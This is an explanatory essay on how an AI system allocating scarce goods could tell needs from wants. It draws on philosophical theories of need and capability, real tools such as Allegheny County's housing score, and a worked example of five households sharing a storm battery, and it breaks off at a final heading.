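# How an AI Allocating Shared Resources Should Separate Needs from Wants

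## Scarce goods, competing requests and the job of the allocator

Resource allocation means dividing a limited stock of a good among people who together ask for more than there is. In ordinary markets, prices largely determine who gets what. Most societies have decided against using prices for certain goods, such as donor organs, places in sought-after state schools or subsidised flats for homeless people, and an institution chooses who gets them. Computer programs now make part of that choice or advise the people who make it. The allocator is the AI system, or the institution using it, that decides who receives a scarce good.

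Some requests to an allocator are for something a person needs, which means they must have it to avoid serious harm, whether or not they want it. Others are for something a person wants but could go without unharmed. Philosophers disagree about where to draw the line between needs and wants, but an allocator has to draw it somewhere and decide how much the distinction should matter.

### What goes in and what comes out

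An allocator starts with requests, facts about the people who make them, and a limited stock. It produces a ranking, which determines who receives an award and who is refused. A refusal depends on who else applied, so someone refused a flat might have received one in a month with fewer applicants, even if their own circumstances were the same.

*Allegheny Housing Assessment* (2026), from the Department of Human Services in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, describes a tool that since August 2020 has helped staff choose who enters two supportive housing programmes. Its statistical models use county records of shelter stays, jail time, medical and psychiatric treatment, child welfare referrals and benefits. They estimate how likely a person is, if left without housing, to experience each of four outcomes in the following year: a psychiatric hospital stay, four or more emergency room visits, a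 jail booking, or homelessness. The tool turns these estimates into points, then converts the points into a single score from 1 to 10. Families who score 7 or more and single people who score 10 are the most likely to get a place.

Each of those four outcomes is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for need, which no one can measure directly. The choice of proxies affects who gets housed. Before the latest update, the score left out future homelessness. When comparing a randomly chosen person who later became homeless with one who did not, the old score ranked the first higher about 54% of the time, barely better than chance. The department then gave homelessness half the weight in the score, and the figure rose to 68%. Because men in the county's data have a higher risk of homelessness than women, the update also cut women's share of the top-scoring single people from 30% to 23%,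 even though no one's circumstances had changed.

Other fields use comparable tools. In *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (2026), Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, some of whom work for the software's vendor, studied a triage tool in three American emergency departments. It recommends an urgency level from 1 to 5 when a patient arrives, and the nurse makes the decision. Assessors in Australian aged care have less say. They cannot change an automated result even when they judge it clinically inappropriate, EconoTimes reported in *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). Australia plans a similar system for disability budgets, in which staff must apply fixed rules to each person's needs assessment, according to the Department of Health's fact sheet *New framework planning*. Programs have also long divided a shared computer's time among its users, and the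 computer scientist Sanmay Das notes that operating systems courses have taught the subject for years.

*Local Justice and the Algorithmic Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources* (Das, 2022) lists the questions that the builder of any such system has to answer. What counts as a good outcome, and how can it be measured? How would a given person fare under each possible award? Which allocation gives the best results within the limits that fairness sets? How will people behave once they know the rules, and will they lie? Machine learning is most obviously useful for predicting how people would fare. It can also help to collect and combine opinions about what a good outcome is, but somebody still has to decide whose opinions to collect and how to use them. The same difficulty arises when doctors speak of "medical need" as if a test could measure it. A blood test may show how likely a transplant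 is to succeed, but whether the patient with the best chance of success should come before the sickest patient is a moral question, as Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel (2009) argue in *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions*.

### Five households and one battery

Suppose a storm has cut off mains electricity and five households must share one battery for a day. They request electricity in kilowatt-hours (kWh). One kWh runs a small electric heater for about an hour.

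| Household | Request | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8 kWh | An oxygen concentrator, which supplies extra oxygen to a person with failing lungs |
| B | 12 kWh | Heating a newborn's room |
| C | 1 kWh | Refrigerating insulin |
| D | 1 kWh | A laptop and router for paid work |
| E | 15 kWh | A hot tub |

The requests total 37 kWh, but the battery holds only 30 on the first day. That is enough to meet A, B, C and D's requests in full, with 8 kWh to spare. If E gets the full 15 kWh, the other four must share 15 when they need 22. Needs are competing with wants, so an allocator that can tell them apart can decide most of the allocation. D is harder to classify because losing a day's pay might only annoy one person but cause another to miss a rent payment.

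On the second day the battery holds 15 kWh. A, B and C alone ask for 21 kWh, so even if D and E get nothing, at least one serious need will not be fully met. Serving A and C in full would leave B with 6 kWh, half of what the newborn's room requires. Serving B and C in full would leave A with 2 kWh for the oxygen. Calling the hot tub a luxury does not help, because the needs are competing with each other. The allocator has to rank them, which calls for some kind of formula.

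### Queues, equal shares and prices

Avoiding any judgment of needs would be convenient, and institutions often try to do so. The rules they use instead are simple and in some ways attractive.

Suppose the allocator uses first come, first served, and the requests arrive in the order E, D, C, B, A. A is last because A was busy looking after someone who could not breathe. On the first day, A gets 1 kWh out of 8. On the second day, E empties the battery before anyone else reaches it.

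The American Thoracic Society, a body of lung and intensive-care specialists, once backed the rule for intensive-care beds as a "natural lottery". The rule also spares doctors from taking a ventilator off one patient to give it to another. Persad and colleagues answer that real queues are nothing like lotteries, because well-off people hear about the good sooner, travel faster, and can wait in line without losing wages or arranging childcare.

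*Preventing Eviction-Caused Homelessness through ML-Informed Distribution of Rental Assistance* (Vajiac, Frey and colleagues, 2024) gives some evidence, again from Allegheny County, of how poorly a queue can prioritise need. A programme there paid the arrears of tenants facing eviction, roughly in the order they had applied. To imitate the waitlist, the researchers picked the 100 tenants who had waited longest since a court allowed their landlord to evict them. On average, about 3 of the 100 turned to homelessness services within a year. The figure was 2 for tenants picked at random, 20 for those picked by the best statistical models, and 15 for those picked by a much cruder rule, which chose the tenants who had been homeless most recently. Most of the improvement therefore came from considering need at all, and rather little from machine learning.

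These figures are somewhat uncertain because the waitlist was an approximation and the records come from years in which some tenants did receive the money. A few of the tenants who look safe in the data may have avoided homelessness only because of the aid. Another finding is harder to dismiss. About 75 people in each group of tenants became homeless within a year of their eviction filing, and about 50 of them had never asked for help, so a waitlist could not have reached them.

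People can also join a queue early. Roth (1993), in a review of the book *Local Justice*, recounts that American doctors had begun putting fetuses on the transplant waiting list so that they would build up waiting time and gain priority. Waiting time had been a tolerable proxy for need, since most patients get worse as they wait. Many fetuses with a failing organ do not, because the mother's circulation supports them until birth. The doctors were acting for their patients, but the organs went to different people than the rule's designers had intended, and the rules for joining the list had to change.

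Equal shares would match needs only if every household needed the same amount. If each household gets 6 kWh on the first day, A is 2 kWh short and B is 6 kWh short, while C and D have 5 kWh more than they can use and E can only partly heat its hot tub. On the second day each gets 3 kWh, which runs the oxygen concentrator for well under half the time required. The economist Amartya Sen made the same objection to the philosopher John Rawls, who judged the justice of a society by how it distributes all-purpose goods such as income and opportunities. As Miller recounts in *Needs-Based Justice*, Sen argued that two citizens with the same share may have very different needs, for instance because one of them has a disability.

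Many goods, such as donor hearts, cannot be divided, so equal treatment has to mean equal chances through a lottery. Persad and colleagues prefer lotteries to queues because lotteries are quick and hard to corrupt, but they would use them only as part of a larger system. A lottery is not enough on its own because it gives a patient who stands to gain forty years the same odds as one who stands to gain four months.

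The remaining option is to use prices. If the five households bid for the battery, the electricity goes to the highest bidder, and a bid depends on how much money a household has as well as how badly it wants the power. A rich household that wants to run a hot tub can outbid a poor household that needs power for a newborn. For scarce life-saving treatment, Persad and colleagues do not treat ability to pay as a plausible option. Das considers only goods for which society has already ruled out markets, while noting that societies differ on which goods those are (Iran has a market in kidneys).

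Inequality of wealth is only part of the problem, though. Even if all five households had the same bank balance, their bids would show how strongly they wanted electricity, not how much going without it would harm them. A 1984 experiment suggests that most people see the difference. As Miller describes it, Menahem Yaari and Maya Bar-Hillel asked people to divide a shipment of grapefruit and avocados between two recipients. In one version, the recipients differed in how much vitamin they could get from each fruit. In the other, which used the same numbers, they differed in how much pleasure they got, as shown by the price they would pay. When vitamins were at stake, respondents overwhelmingly chose the division that gave both recipients the same amount. When pleasure was at stake, the most popular choice was the division that produced the most in total, even though one person got twice as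 much as the other. Popular opinion does not settle what is just, but an allocator that relied on bids could not tell these two cases apart. Prices may still be a sensible way to hand out whatever remains once the needs are met, such as the spare 8 kWh on the first day.

### Three kinds of goods

How hard it is to separate needs from wants depends a lot on what the allocator is handing out. Miller sorts goods into three kinds. Some, such as wheelchairs and medicines, are useful only for meeting needs. Others, such as prizes and badges of honour, have nothing to do with need. The third kind, which includes money, food and housing, can meet a need, but people still value these goods after the need is met.

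Few people who walk easily would ask for a wheelchair, so an allocator of wheelchairs mainly has to compare needs, which is still difficult. Need is the wrong basis for awarding medals, since a medal for bravery is meant to recognize bravery. Needs and wants are hard to separate when the good is money, food, housing, electricity or computing time, because you can't tell from the good itself how it will be used. A request for 12 kWh looks the same whether it is for a newborn or a hot tub. The allocator has to learn the purpose from somewhere else, often from the person asking, who has a reason to overstate the need. A single request may also contain both a need and a want. The first several kilowatt-hours in B's request keep the baby safe, and the last one or two may only make the room pleasant for the parents.

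People do not always allocate by need alone, even when a good only meets needs. Miller reports an experiment in which participants wanted to give extra medicine to recipients who had contributed more to a shared task, even when those recipients had no use for the extra and another person's need went unmet. Miller understandably finds this surprising. The result suggests that an allocator that goes strictly by need will sometimes offend the people it serves, even when it is allocating medicine.

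### Local justice

Institutions faced these problems long before computers did. The political theorist Jon Elster named the subject "local justice", which he defines in his chapter *Justice and the allocation of scarce resources* (1993) as the allocation by institutions of scarce goods and necessary burdens. He observes there that different arenas use different principles. His book *Local Justice* (1992) covers college admissions, organ transplants, layoffs and conscription.

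Institutions use different rules to allocate scarce goods. Unionised firms often lay off the newest workers first, and honours go by merit. Das finds three approaches among institutions that consider people's welfare. Homelessness services in most of the United States put the most vulnerable first. Some selective state schools admit the children who will be the most accomplished when they leave, even if the school adds little. Battlefield medics practise triage, sorting patients by urgency and expected benefit when they can't treat everyone at once. They turn to those whom treatment will improve the most, passing over both the lightly wounded and the dying. These three rules can each select a different person from the same list.

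Rules also tend to work badly outside the situation they were made for. Elster describes adoption agencies that screened out applicants over forty, single parents, working wives and low-income families. With many couples hoping for each healthy infant, this screen at least shortened the list. But the agencies applied it just as strictly to disabled and minority infants, whom few people wanted to adopt, and so made their adoption even less likely. An AI system that applied one ranking rule to transplants, housing and computing time could repeat that mistake on a larger scale. Using a separate rule for each good carries a different risk. Das warns that decisions that are each fair locally can add up to unfairness for a particular group if the same people keep losing.

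Elster mainly wanted to describe and explain what institutions do. If a hospital or a draft board has followed a rule for decades, that is some evidence that people can tolerate it, but Elster also found that the arguments for such rules were sometimes thinly disguised self-interest. The five households have no tradition to rely on. Whoever programs the battery has to start with the requests and decide whether to group D's laptop with the insulin or with the hot tub.

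## What makes a request a need

Any of the five households could phrase its request as a need. Household A needs 8 kWh to run the oxygen concentrator, and household E needs 15 kWh to heat the hot tub. Both sentences are true, so an allocator cannot sort the requests by the word "need" alone. Philosophers have argued for decades over how the two differ, and several have proposed tests an allocator could use.

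### Needed for what?

In 1965 the political philosopher Brian Barry argued that the idea of need does nothing to separate one request from another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Needs in Moral and Political Philosophy*, he read every claim of the form "A needs X" as short for "A needs X in order to Y". If someone says that Mary needs a hat, we can ask what for, and the answer might be to avoid sunburn. Barry thought that only the end, Y, matters morally. He granted that in some core cases everyone can guess the end, such as health, but he thought that need still had no force of its own. An allocator that accepted his view could drop the word and compare purposes. It would put a request for oxygen ahead of one for a bath because breathing matters more than bathing.

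The philosopher David Wiggins replied that the word "need" has two senses. In the instrumental sense, the purpose can be anything, as when an arsonist needs a match. In the sense he calls absolute or categorical, the word's meaning fixes the purpose, which is to avoid harm. That is why it would be bizarre to ask what a baby needs a clean nappy for. *Basic needs in normative contexts* (Pölzler, 2021) gives the example of a hunger striker, who needs food despite having no goal of eating. Wiggins also had a political motive. Soran Reader recounts in *A Philosophy of Need* that he was outraged by plans for London ring roads in which a vast number of small time savings for drivers outweighed the destruction of people's homes.

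Wiggins's reply has little support as a claim about language. Fletcher, in *Needing and Necessity*, compares "Hillary needs water" with "Hillary needs 2,383 delegates to win the nomination". He argues that "needs" has the same meaning in both and works like "must": some standard requires the thing needed, and the context supplies the standard. Shaw (2023), in *The Necessity of 'Need'*, agrees that few now accept two separate meanings, but argues that the grammatical difference between "needs" and "has a need" partly vindicates Wiggins. An evil king can say that Tom needs executing, yet nobody would say that Tom has a need for execution. Shaw argues that this is because having a need typically concerns one's own welfare.

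An allocator doesn't have to settle the linguistic question. Barry is right that it has to ask what each request is for. But it then has to rank those purposes, which requires recognising serious harm, and that is what Wiggins was trying to isolate.

### Wanting something very badly

In *Preference and urgency*, the philosopher T. M. Scanlon (1975) argues that the strength of a person's claim on strangers depends on what the interest is, not on how much it matters to that person. He imagines a man who would go without a decent diet to build a monument to his god. The man may care more about the monument than about food. Scanlon denies that strangers therefore owe him as much help with the monument as with getting enough to eat, even if both kinds of help would burden them equally. The man may have some claim to help with the monument, but a weaker one. By the same reasoning, E's claim on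 the battery would be no stronger if E would rather skip dinner than the hot tub.

Scanlon calls a standard for comparing people's claims subjective if it rests only on their preferences, and objective otherwise. He thinks people in fact use objective standards, though he concedes that the reasons for doing so seem inconclusive and possibly circular. The reasoning would be circular if, for example, we called food urgent because we think hungry people have a strong claim to it, and then explained their claim by the urgency of food.

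His later lecture *The Status of Well-Being* suggests a way to reduce the circularity. People can usually say what is good about something they want, and that feature, rather than the wanting, is their reason for pursuing it. The reason to learn French, for example, is the enjoyment and other benefits of speaking it. An allocator can therefore ask whether the reason behind a desire, rather than its strength, gives other people a reason to help.

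Bruenig (2013), in *TM Scanlon is wrong about in-kind benefits and you might be too*, objects to using the monument example in debates about whether to give poor people money or goods. He argues that a cash transfer is income like any other and belongs to the person who receives it. If monuments are a bad use of money, he says, the state should ban them for rich and poor alike. His argument may well be right for money that someone already owns, but no household yet has a right to any particular share of the battery, and Scanlon's question is who should get it.

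### Running the tests on the battery

If desire is a poor guide, the allocator has to look for harm. Harry Frankfurt (1984) starts by asking whether a need rests on a desire that the person controls. E's need for hot water disappears as soon as E stops wanting a bath, so going without does E no harm of the relevant kind. Someone with an addiction cannot get rid of the desire, and a sick person needs medicine whether or not they want it. Frankfurt gives needs like these two special moral force. The requests of A, B and C pass his test easily, because no change of mind would help a failing lung, a cold newborn or a person with diabetes.

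Frankfurt's test is less clear for household D, which wants to run a laptop and router for paid work. D chose the job, but the job pays the rent, and D did not choose to need housing. The request is a want if the allocator considers only the job, but a need if it also considers the housing that the job pays for.

Wiggins looks at several features of a need separately. He considers how bad the harm would be, how urgent it is to prevent it, how entrenched the need is (how far it resists change), and whether something else could meet it. He calls a need vital if the harm is bad, the need is entrenched and almost nothing can substitute for the good. On the battery requests, his questions might get these answers:

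| Household | How bad is the harm? | How soon? | Could the need change? | Could something else meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Possibly fatal | Perhaps within minutes | No | Bottled oxygen, if A has any |
| B | Possibly fatal | Within hours | Not while the baby is so young | A neighbour's warm room |
| C | Grave, if the insulin spoils | Within days | No | A cool box with ice |
| D | From annoyance to a missed rent payment | Days or weeks | Slowly, by changing jobs | A desk somewhere with power |
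| E | Disappointment | Tonight | Yes | Almost any other pleasant evening |

The last column can change the allocation most easily. If A has a full oxygen cylinder, A still needs oxygen but doesn't need the battery that day. If B's neighbours have a warm room to share, B needs warmth just as much but may not need all 12 kWh.

Wiggins also offers a more exact definition, which Colton (2023) sets out and criticises in *To Have a Need*. Roughly, a person needs something if they have it in every realistic and acceptable future in which they escape harm. The word "acceptable" rules out some ways of managing without the thing. For example, people need money for shoes partly because stealing shoes is not an acceptable alternative.

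Wiggins's definition is too strict for Household C. The insulin might survive a day without refrigeration, so C could get no electricity and come to no harm, which by this definition means C does not need the refrigerator. Colton points out that people need seatbelts and vaccinations even though, with luck, they would be fine without them, and so extends the definition to things that reduce danger. An allocator should do the same, or it would have to refuse C until the insulin had certainly gone bad.

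The remaining tests concern what a person must be able to do. David Braybrooke counts something as a basic need if people could not carry out four social roles without it: citizen, parent, householder and worker. His list includes food, water, rest, companionship, education, sexual activity, recreation and freedom from harassment. This test helps D, since work is one of the four roles, and E could try to use it too, since a hot tub is recreation. But a general need may already be met. Everyone needs sleep, but someone who has just slept well does not need a bed now. E would have to show that they had gone without recreation for some time.

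In *A Theory of Human Need* (1991), Len Doyal and Ian Gough start from the thought that people have very different goals but need some of the same things to pursue any of them. Gough (2014), in *Climate Change and Sustainable Welfare*, restates the theory. People suffer serious harm, on this account, when something badly hampers them in pursuing the goals they value. To avoid it, people need physical health and autonomy, which means being able to make informed choices about what to do and how to do it. Eleven intermediate needs serve these two:

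- **For health:** nutritious food and clean water, protective housing, a safe living environment, a safe working environment, safe birth control and child-bearing, and appropriate health care.
- **For autonomy:** significant close relationships, security in childhood, physical security, economic security, and appropriate education.

The definition doesn't fit B's newborn well, since a newborn has no such goals yet. Fletcher raises this objection to accounts that tie need to a being's own aims, because newborns clearly need nourishment. The list still covers the baby through housing, health care and security in childhood, so an allocator using it would get the right answer.

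Miller counts a need as met when the person can live a minimally decent life in their own society. Some needs, such as food, arise in every society. Others are societal, such as being able to read, which a decent life requires in a technologically advanced country but not everywhere. Colton thinks that we set a higher threshold in ordinary speech. When friends say their lives are merely okay, we keep asking what they need until they are doing well. This seems right about how people talk, but an allocator with very little to give has reason to prefer Miller's lower threshold. A threshold of "doing well" would turn many comforts into needs, which the allocator would still have to rank.

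Unlike these, Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of needs is a theory of what drives people. Gough rejects it for this purpose because people can desire things that harm them and not desire things they need.

### Needs and satisfiers

A sceptic might answer that every list of needs is just a list of local habits. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the hypothetical example of members of a Bedouin tribe who claim to need camels, pita bread, good copies of the Koran and swords, and young New Yorkers who claim to need fast internet and reliable mass transit. No single list could include everything people say they need.

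Defenders of need reply by separating needs from satisfiers, the particular goods or services that meet a need in a given place. A camel and a subway train both meet a need to get around. People in the Arctic and in a malarial region both need protection from the hazards around them, but thick clothing may provide it in one place and mosquito nets in the other. Needs vary much less than satisfiers. Gough cites a survey by Sabina Alkire, who found thirty-nine lists of the dimensions of human development. She looked closely at nine and saw that they overlapped widely. One of the lists comes from the capability approach, a rival account that starts from what people are able to do and be.

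Gough compares satisfiers by the property that lets them meet the need. Cuisines differ, but nearly all foods supply calories, so one can ask whether a meal has enough. The battery's allocator could do something similar. B needs a room warm enough for a newborn rather than 12 kWh as such, and the number of kilowatt-hours depends on the size of the room, the weather and the heater. If B borrows a more efficient heater, the request should shrink even though the need stays the same.

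Internet access, refrigeration and central heating were once merely wants but are now often treated as needs. Satisfiers explain the internet's change in status better than the objection that a need is only a want society has come to expect. People always needed an income and access to services, and the internet became a satisfier for those needs when employers, banks and public offices moved their business online and stopped offering alternatives. The same object can also be a satisfier for one household and a luxury for another, since C needs a refrigerator to protect insulin while another household might use one only to chill drinks.

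This reply is weak because almost any want becomes a satisfier if the need is described broadly enough, as when E called the hot tub recreation. An allocator therefore also has to ask whether the person would suffer serious harm without this particular satisfier, given what else is available. Internet access meets that standard for many people today. A television, which critics of need also mention, is harder to defend unless it is someone's main contact with the outside world.

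### Experts, applicants and a library

The tests let an outsider tell people that they need something they haven't asked for, or that they don't need something they think they need. Critics call this paternalism and worry that officials will misjudge people's needs or abuse the power to define them.

Doyal and Gough accept that identifying a need sometimes takes expert knowledge. A person with diabetes needs insulin even if they have never heard of it. But they insist that experts must combine this knowledge with the experience of the people whose needs are in question, and Gough points to many top-down schemes that ignored local conditions, with oppressive or absurd results. In the battery example, a heating engineer knows how much power it takes to warm a nursery, but only B knows that the window is cracked. Doyal and Gough welcome compromise over how best to meet a need, but not over what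 the basic needs are.

Recognising a person's need also does not give anyone the right to force them to meet it. The hunger striker needs food, but an official who accepts this can still respect the refusal to eat. An allocator can offer power for the oxygen concentrator to A and leave A free to decline it.

James Griffin describes a group of scholars who must choose between an extension to their library and exercise equipment for their health. The equipment looks like a need, while the extension is only an informed desire because it depends on aims peculiar to scholars. The scholars prefer the extension, and Griffin finds it odd to suppose that anyone is obliged to give them the equipment, which they value less.

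Griffin seems right about the scholars, but his example is weaker than it might appear. The scholars need exercise, and the equipment is only one way to meet that need; they could also go for a walk. More importantly, they are choosing between two benefits for themselves, whereas the five households are competing with one another. A preference that should decide how someone spends their own share need not entitle them to a larger one. If the library extension used up money that would have paid for another group's medicine, the scholars' enthusiasm would carry much less weight.

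Scanlon's later lecture gives Griffin some further support. Suppose someone has good reason to become an artist or a labour organiser, although the career will leave them worse off overall, and they cannot do it without help. Scanlon thinks friends or relatives may have reason to help, but that this may depend on whether the helper is a friend, a lover or a parent. An allocator is none of these, and it deals with strangers who are competing with other strangers, as in Scanlon's monument example.

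### Household D

Pölzler uses his own laptop as an example of an instrumental need, since he needs it only to work on an article. Fardell (2022), in *Well-Being as Need Satisfaction*, describes a similar doubt about painters, who need canvas and brushes to paint but may not need to be painters. Frankfurt calls such a need the person's "own concoction".

A few more facts are often enough to classify D's request. If D is paid by the day and rent is due on Friday, a day without power could put D's home at risk, so the request rests on a need for housing. If D has a salary and an employer who won't mind the lost day, the request is discretionary. In either case, D can manage without the battery if a nearby library has power and a free desk.

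But suppose that D has enough savings to pay the rent for a year, so nobody will be cold, hungry or homeless, and that missing today's deadline would end a career that took ten years to build. The tests now give different answers even when the allocator knows all the facts. Frankfurt's test counts against D, who could in principle come to want another career. Braybrooke's counts in D's favour only if D could find no other work. Doyal and Gough could say that D still has economic security, but they also treat the opportunity to take part in socially significant activities, including production, as part of autonomy. Miller's test depends on whether losing a career takes a person below a decent life in that society, and people there might disagree about that.

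Fardell argues that some commitments are not concoctions. People cannot drop them at will, and nothing else makes up for losing them. Fardell calls what such a commitment requires a "personal need". D's career might give rise to one, but so might the monument. Fardell also does not claim that other people must always help to meet personal needs. The idea explains why the loss could be terrible for D, but it does not show that D has a claim on the battery.

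Whether D's laptop counts as a need matters more at some supply levels than at others. With 30 kWh, D gets power either way, so the allocator doesn't have to classify the laptop. With 15 kWh, any power for D comes out of someone's oxygen, warmth or insulin, and D should probably wait even if the career is a need, because the harm to D is less grave. The classification matters most with exactly 22 kWh, because A, B and C take 21 and D either receives the last one as a need or competes for it with the hot tub.

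### Questions to ask of a request

Before any requests arrive, the people responsible for an allocator have to decide what level of harm counts, whether that is death, serious illness or falling below a decent life. They should apply the same level to everyone. The allocator can then put these questions to each request:

1. What is the good for, and what does that purpose serve in turn? D's laptop looks like a preference until the answers reach the rent.
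2. What would happen to this person without it? The answer should cover how bad the harm would be, how soon it would come and how likely it is.
3. Could the person escape the harm by giving up an aim, and would it be reasonable to expect that of them?
4. Could something less scarce do the same job? A spare oxygen cylinder could free up to 8 kWh for the other households.
5. How much of the good does it take to prevent the harm? Past that amount, the rest of the request is discretionary, even when it comes from a household as badly off as B.
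6. Who supplied the answers, and could someone who knows the facts better correct them? Sometimes that will be a doctor or an engineer, and sometimes the person who made the request.

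## Capabilities: what people can do with what they are given

Equal shares of the battery would treat the five households equally only if what matters is how much electricity each one gets. Amartya Sen thought that what matters is what people can do and be with the goods they have. This idea grew into the capability approach, which the philosopher Martha Nussbaum developed further and which is now the main rival to theories based on need.

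### One man and three kinds of equality

In his Stanford lecture *Equality of What?*, Sen (1979) asked what egalitarians should want to equalize. He tested three existing answers on the case of a disabled man.

Utilitarians want the greatest total satisfaction, so they give the next pound to whoever would get the most satisfaction from it. Sen supposes that the disabled man gets half as much satisfaction from any given income as his neighbour, a "pleasure-wizard". If we also suppose that satisfaction grows with the square root of income, the way to get the largest total from £100 is to give the neighbour £80 and the disabled man £20. The disabled man would have been worse off even with an equal income, and now he has a quarter of his neighbour's. Sen objects that when disabled people gain less from extra money, utilitarians make their position worse. He doesn't claim that disabled people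 always gain less.

By Rawls's measure, the disabled man has no claim to anything extra if he has the same income and rights as his neighbour. Rawls defended leaving such people out of his theory by arguing that hard cases arouse pity and anxiety, which can distract our moral judgement. Sen replied that leaving them out for fear of making a mistake may guarantee the opposite mistake. He added that the problem goes beyond a few hard cases, because people's needs vary with their health, climate, working conditions and body size.

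The remaining answer is to equalise total satisfaction. This helps the disabled man as long as his disability makes him unhappy. But Sen supposes that he has a jolly disposition, expects little from life, or believes he will be rewarded after death. He is then as satisfied as anyone else, so he loses his claim even though he still can't get about.

Sen concluded that all three answers leave out "basic capabilities", such as the ability to move about, get enough food, have clothes and shelter, and take part in the life of the community. His argument works only if we agree that the cheerful man still has a claim to help. Most people probably would, since it would be odd for a disability service to take back a wheelchair because its user was cheerful. Sen still considered happiness relevant, and he offered basic capabilities only as a partial guide to equality.

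### Turning goods into opportunities

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011) sets out the vocabulary that later writers use. A functioning is something a person does or is, such as voting or being well nourished, and a capability is the real opportunity to achieve it. Someone with a legal right to vote lacks the capability if the polling station is 200 kilometres away and they have no transport. Someone with the same right who lives next door but chooses not to vote has the capability without the functioning. Fasting differs from starving in the same way, because a person who is fasting could eat.

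A conversion factor is the degree to which a person can turn a good into a functioning. A bicycle gives a lot of mobility to someone who learned to ride as a child and none to someone who is physically unable to ride. Conversion factors can be personal, like these, social (in some places custom keeps women off bicycles), or environmental (there may be no decent road).

Disability shows how much conversion factors can matter. Suppose Dina and Karl each receive £1,000 a month. Karl spends £200 of this on hiring and repairing his wheelchair, which leaves him £800 for everything else. Travel also costs him more, because the town's buses have no ramps and he has to take taxis at £10 a ride, while Dina can take a bus for £2. If each of them sets aside £100 for travel, Dina can make 50 trips and Karl 10.

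An allocator with £200 for their travel could equalise their trips by giving Karl about £167 and Dina £33, which would buy between 16 and 17 trips each. If the town instead fitted ramps to its buses, Karl's £100 would buy 50 trips too, and the wheelchair would be his only extra cost. An allocator that only hands out money can't fit ramps, but it could use its records to show the council how many people are asking for taxi fares because the buses have no ramps.

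An allocator also has to examine capabilities together. The encyclopedia describes a poor single parent who could take a job that feeds the family or stay home to look after the children, but can't do both. If an AI allocating care hours asked about each option separately, it would find that the parent can work and can care for the children, and it might refuse help to someone who badly needs it.

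### People who ask for little

Sen's cheerful man has what philosophers call adaptive preferences. People who have long been deprived often cope by lowering their expectations. They may then say they are satisfied, or ask for very little, because they no longer think anything better is possible.

This is a serious problem for an allocator that ranks applicants by how strongly they say they want something. Two people with the same illness might apply for help at home. One has recently lost a partner who did the cooking and washing, and asks for twenty hours a week. The other has managed alone for ten years, washes once a week and asks for three. If the allocator goes by what they request, it will give most of the hours to the person who has been deprived for the shorter time, even if both applicants are honest.

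An allocator can reduce the problem by asking people what they can do instead of how they feel about it. Someone resigned to hardship is less likely to understate it when asked "How often can you have a bath?" than when asked "Are you coping?" Some people will still say they can manage when they can't, and a home visit or a nurse's report may help in those cases.

Correcting for adaptive preferences is also risky, because officials could dismiss anything an applicant says as the result of low expectations. Sen later described capabilities as freedoms to do and be what people "have reason to value", which allows for people being wrong about their own lives. Some readers take this to mean that people must have reasoned their way to valuing something themselves, others that they would endorse it after proper reflection or public discussion, and others that it must be valuable whatever they think.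 The last reading would let an allocator overrule an applicant quite freely. It seems safer to offer the second applicant more than three hours and let them turn it down.

### Ten capabilities or an open list

Nussbaum thinks that justice requires a definite list. She names ten central capabilities, and argues that a life without any one of them falls below human dignity:

1. **Life:** not dying prematurely.
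2. **Bodily health:** being in good health, with adequate food and shelter.
3. **Bodily integrity:** moving about freely and being safe from violence.
4. **Senses, imagination and thought:** being able to think and create, with the education this takes.
5. **Emotions:** being able to love and to grieve.
6. **Practical reason:** forming an idea of a good life and planning one's own.
7. **Affiliation:** living with other people and being treated with respect.
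8. **Other species:** living with concern for animals and nature.
9. **Play:** laughing and enjoying recreation.
10. **Control over one's environment:** taking part in politics, owning property and being able to seek work.

Nussbaum holds that governments owe every citizen at least a threshold level of each of the ten capabilities. She denies that a large amount of one can make up for too little of another. The list is abstract so that each country can decide what the capabilities require locally.

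On the battery's first day, Nussbaum's thresholds give sensible guidance. An appeal to play by Household E would fail for the same reason as its appeal to recreation on Braybrooke's list. On the second day, there isn't enough electricity for both A's oxygen and B's heating. Both protect central capabilities, and Nussbaum refuses to trade one capability against another, so her theory gives the allocator no way to choose. It does explain why whoever goes without has suffered an injustice, and why the government should have provided a bigger battery.

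Sen refuses to endorse "one pre-determined canonical list of capabilities, chosen by theorists", partly because a theorist who writes the list imposes an idea of the good life on people who should decide for themselves through public discussion. He also argued in the 1979 lecture that the relative importance of different capabilities depends on the society. Nussbaum describes her list as open to revision, so she and Sen disagree more about who should write a list than about whether it can change.

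Sen has never explained in detail how the public should choose a list of capabilities. The encyclopedia cites Morten Fibieger Byskov's count of at least fourteen methods that others have proposed, from deriving a list from a basic principle to asking the people concerned. A computer program can't run on an open list, so if Sen is right, the people responsible for an allocator should settle its list publicly before any requests arrive and set a date for reopening it.

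### Needs against capabilities

Thinking about global poverty centered on basic needs in the 1970s and early 1980s, then shifted largely to capabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on needs reviews the criticisms that Sen and others made of the basic needs approach. One was that it focused on commodities. This was unfair to many theorists of need, whose lists included employment and companionship, though it may have been fairer to the agencies that applied their ideas. Sen also worried that a concern with minimum requirements would weaken people's opposition to inequality above the minimum. Need alone does indeed leave open who should get the battery's spare 8 kWh on the first day.

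The most prominent objection to theories of need is that they neglect choice. Defenders reply that people can refuse what they are offered, and that choice is sometimes worth very little. When a village gets clean water for the first time, there is no reason to keep the polluted well open just to give the villagers a choice. Capability theorists accept part of this reply. They generally agree that infants, who cannot choose, should get the functioning itself, so an allocator should make sure that B's newborn is actually warm.

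Choice matters more when an adult has used an opportunity badly. Suppose someone receives enough electricity to heat their flat, uses it for something else, and asks for more in the evening. Some capability theorists would hold the person responsible, because they had a real opportunity to be warm. But the person is still cold, which is enough to support a new claim on most accounts of need. Capability theorists disagree about how much responsibility to build into the theory.

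Theorists of need also have a strong objection to the capability approach. Being able to buy a fancy sports car is a capability, and so is being able to choose between two equally good brands of washing liquid, but someone who lacks these may have no claim on anyone. To say which capabilities matter, Sen had to mark some as basic, and Nussbaum had to write her list. Both were then working out what people must have for a minimally decent life, as theorists of need had already been doing.

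The objection seems like the right test of the approach, because an allocator that switches from needs to capabilities still has to separate the newborn's heating from the hot tub. But the switch does give it a better account of how much of a good each person requires.

### From capabilities to a score

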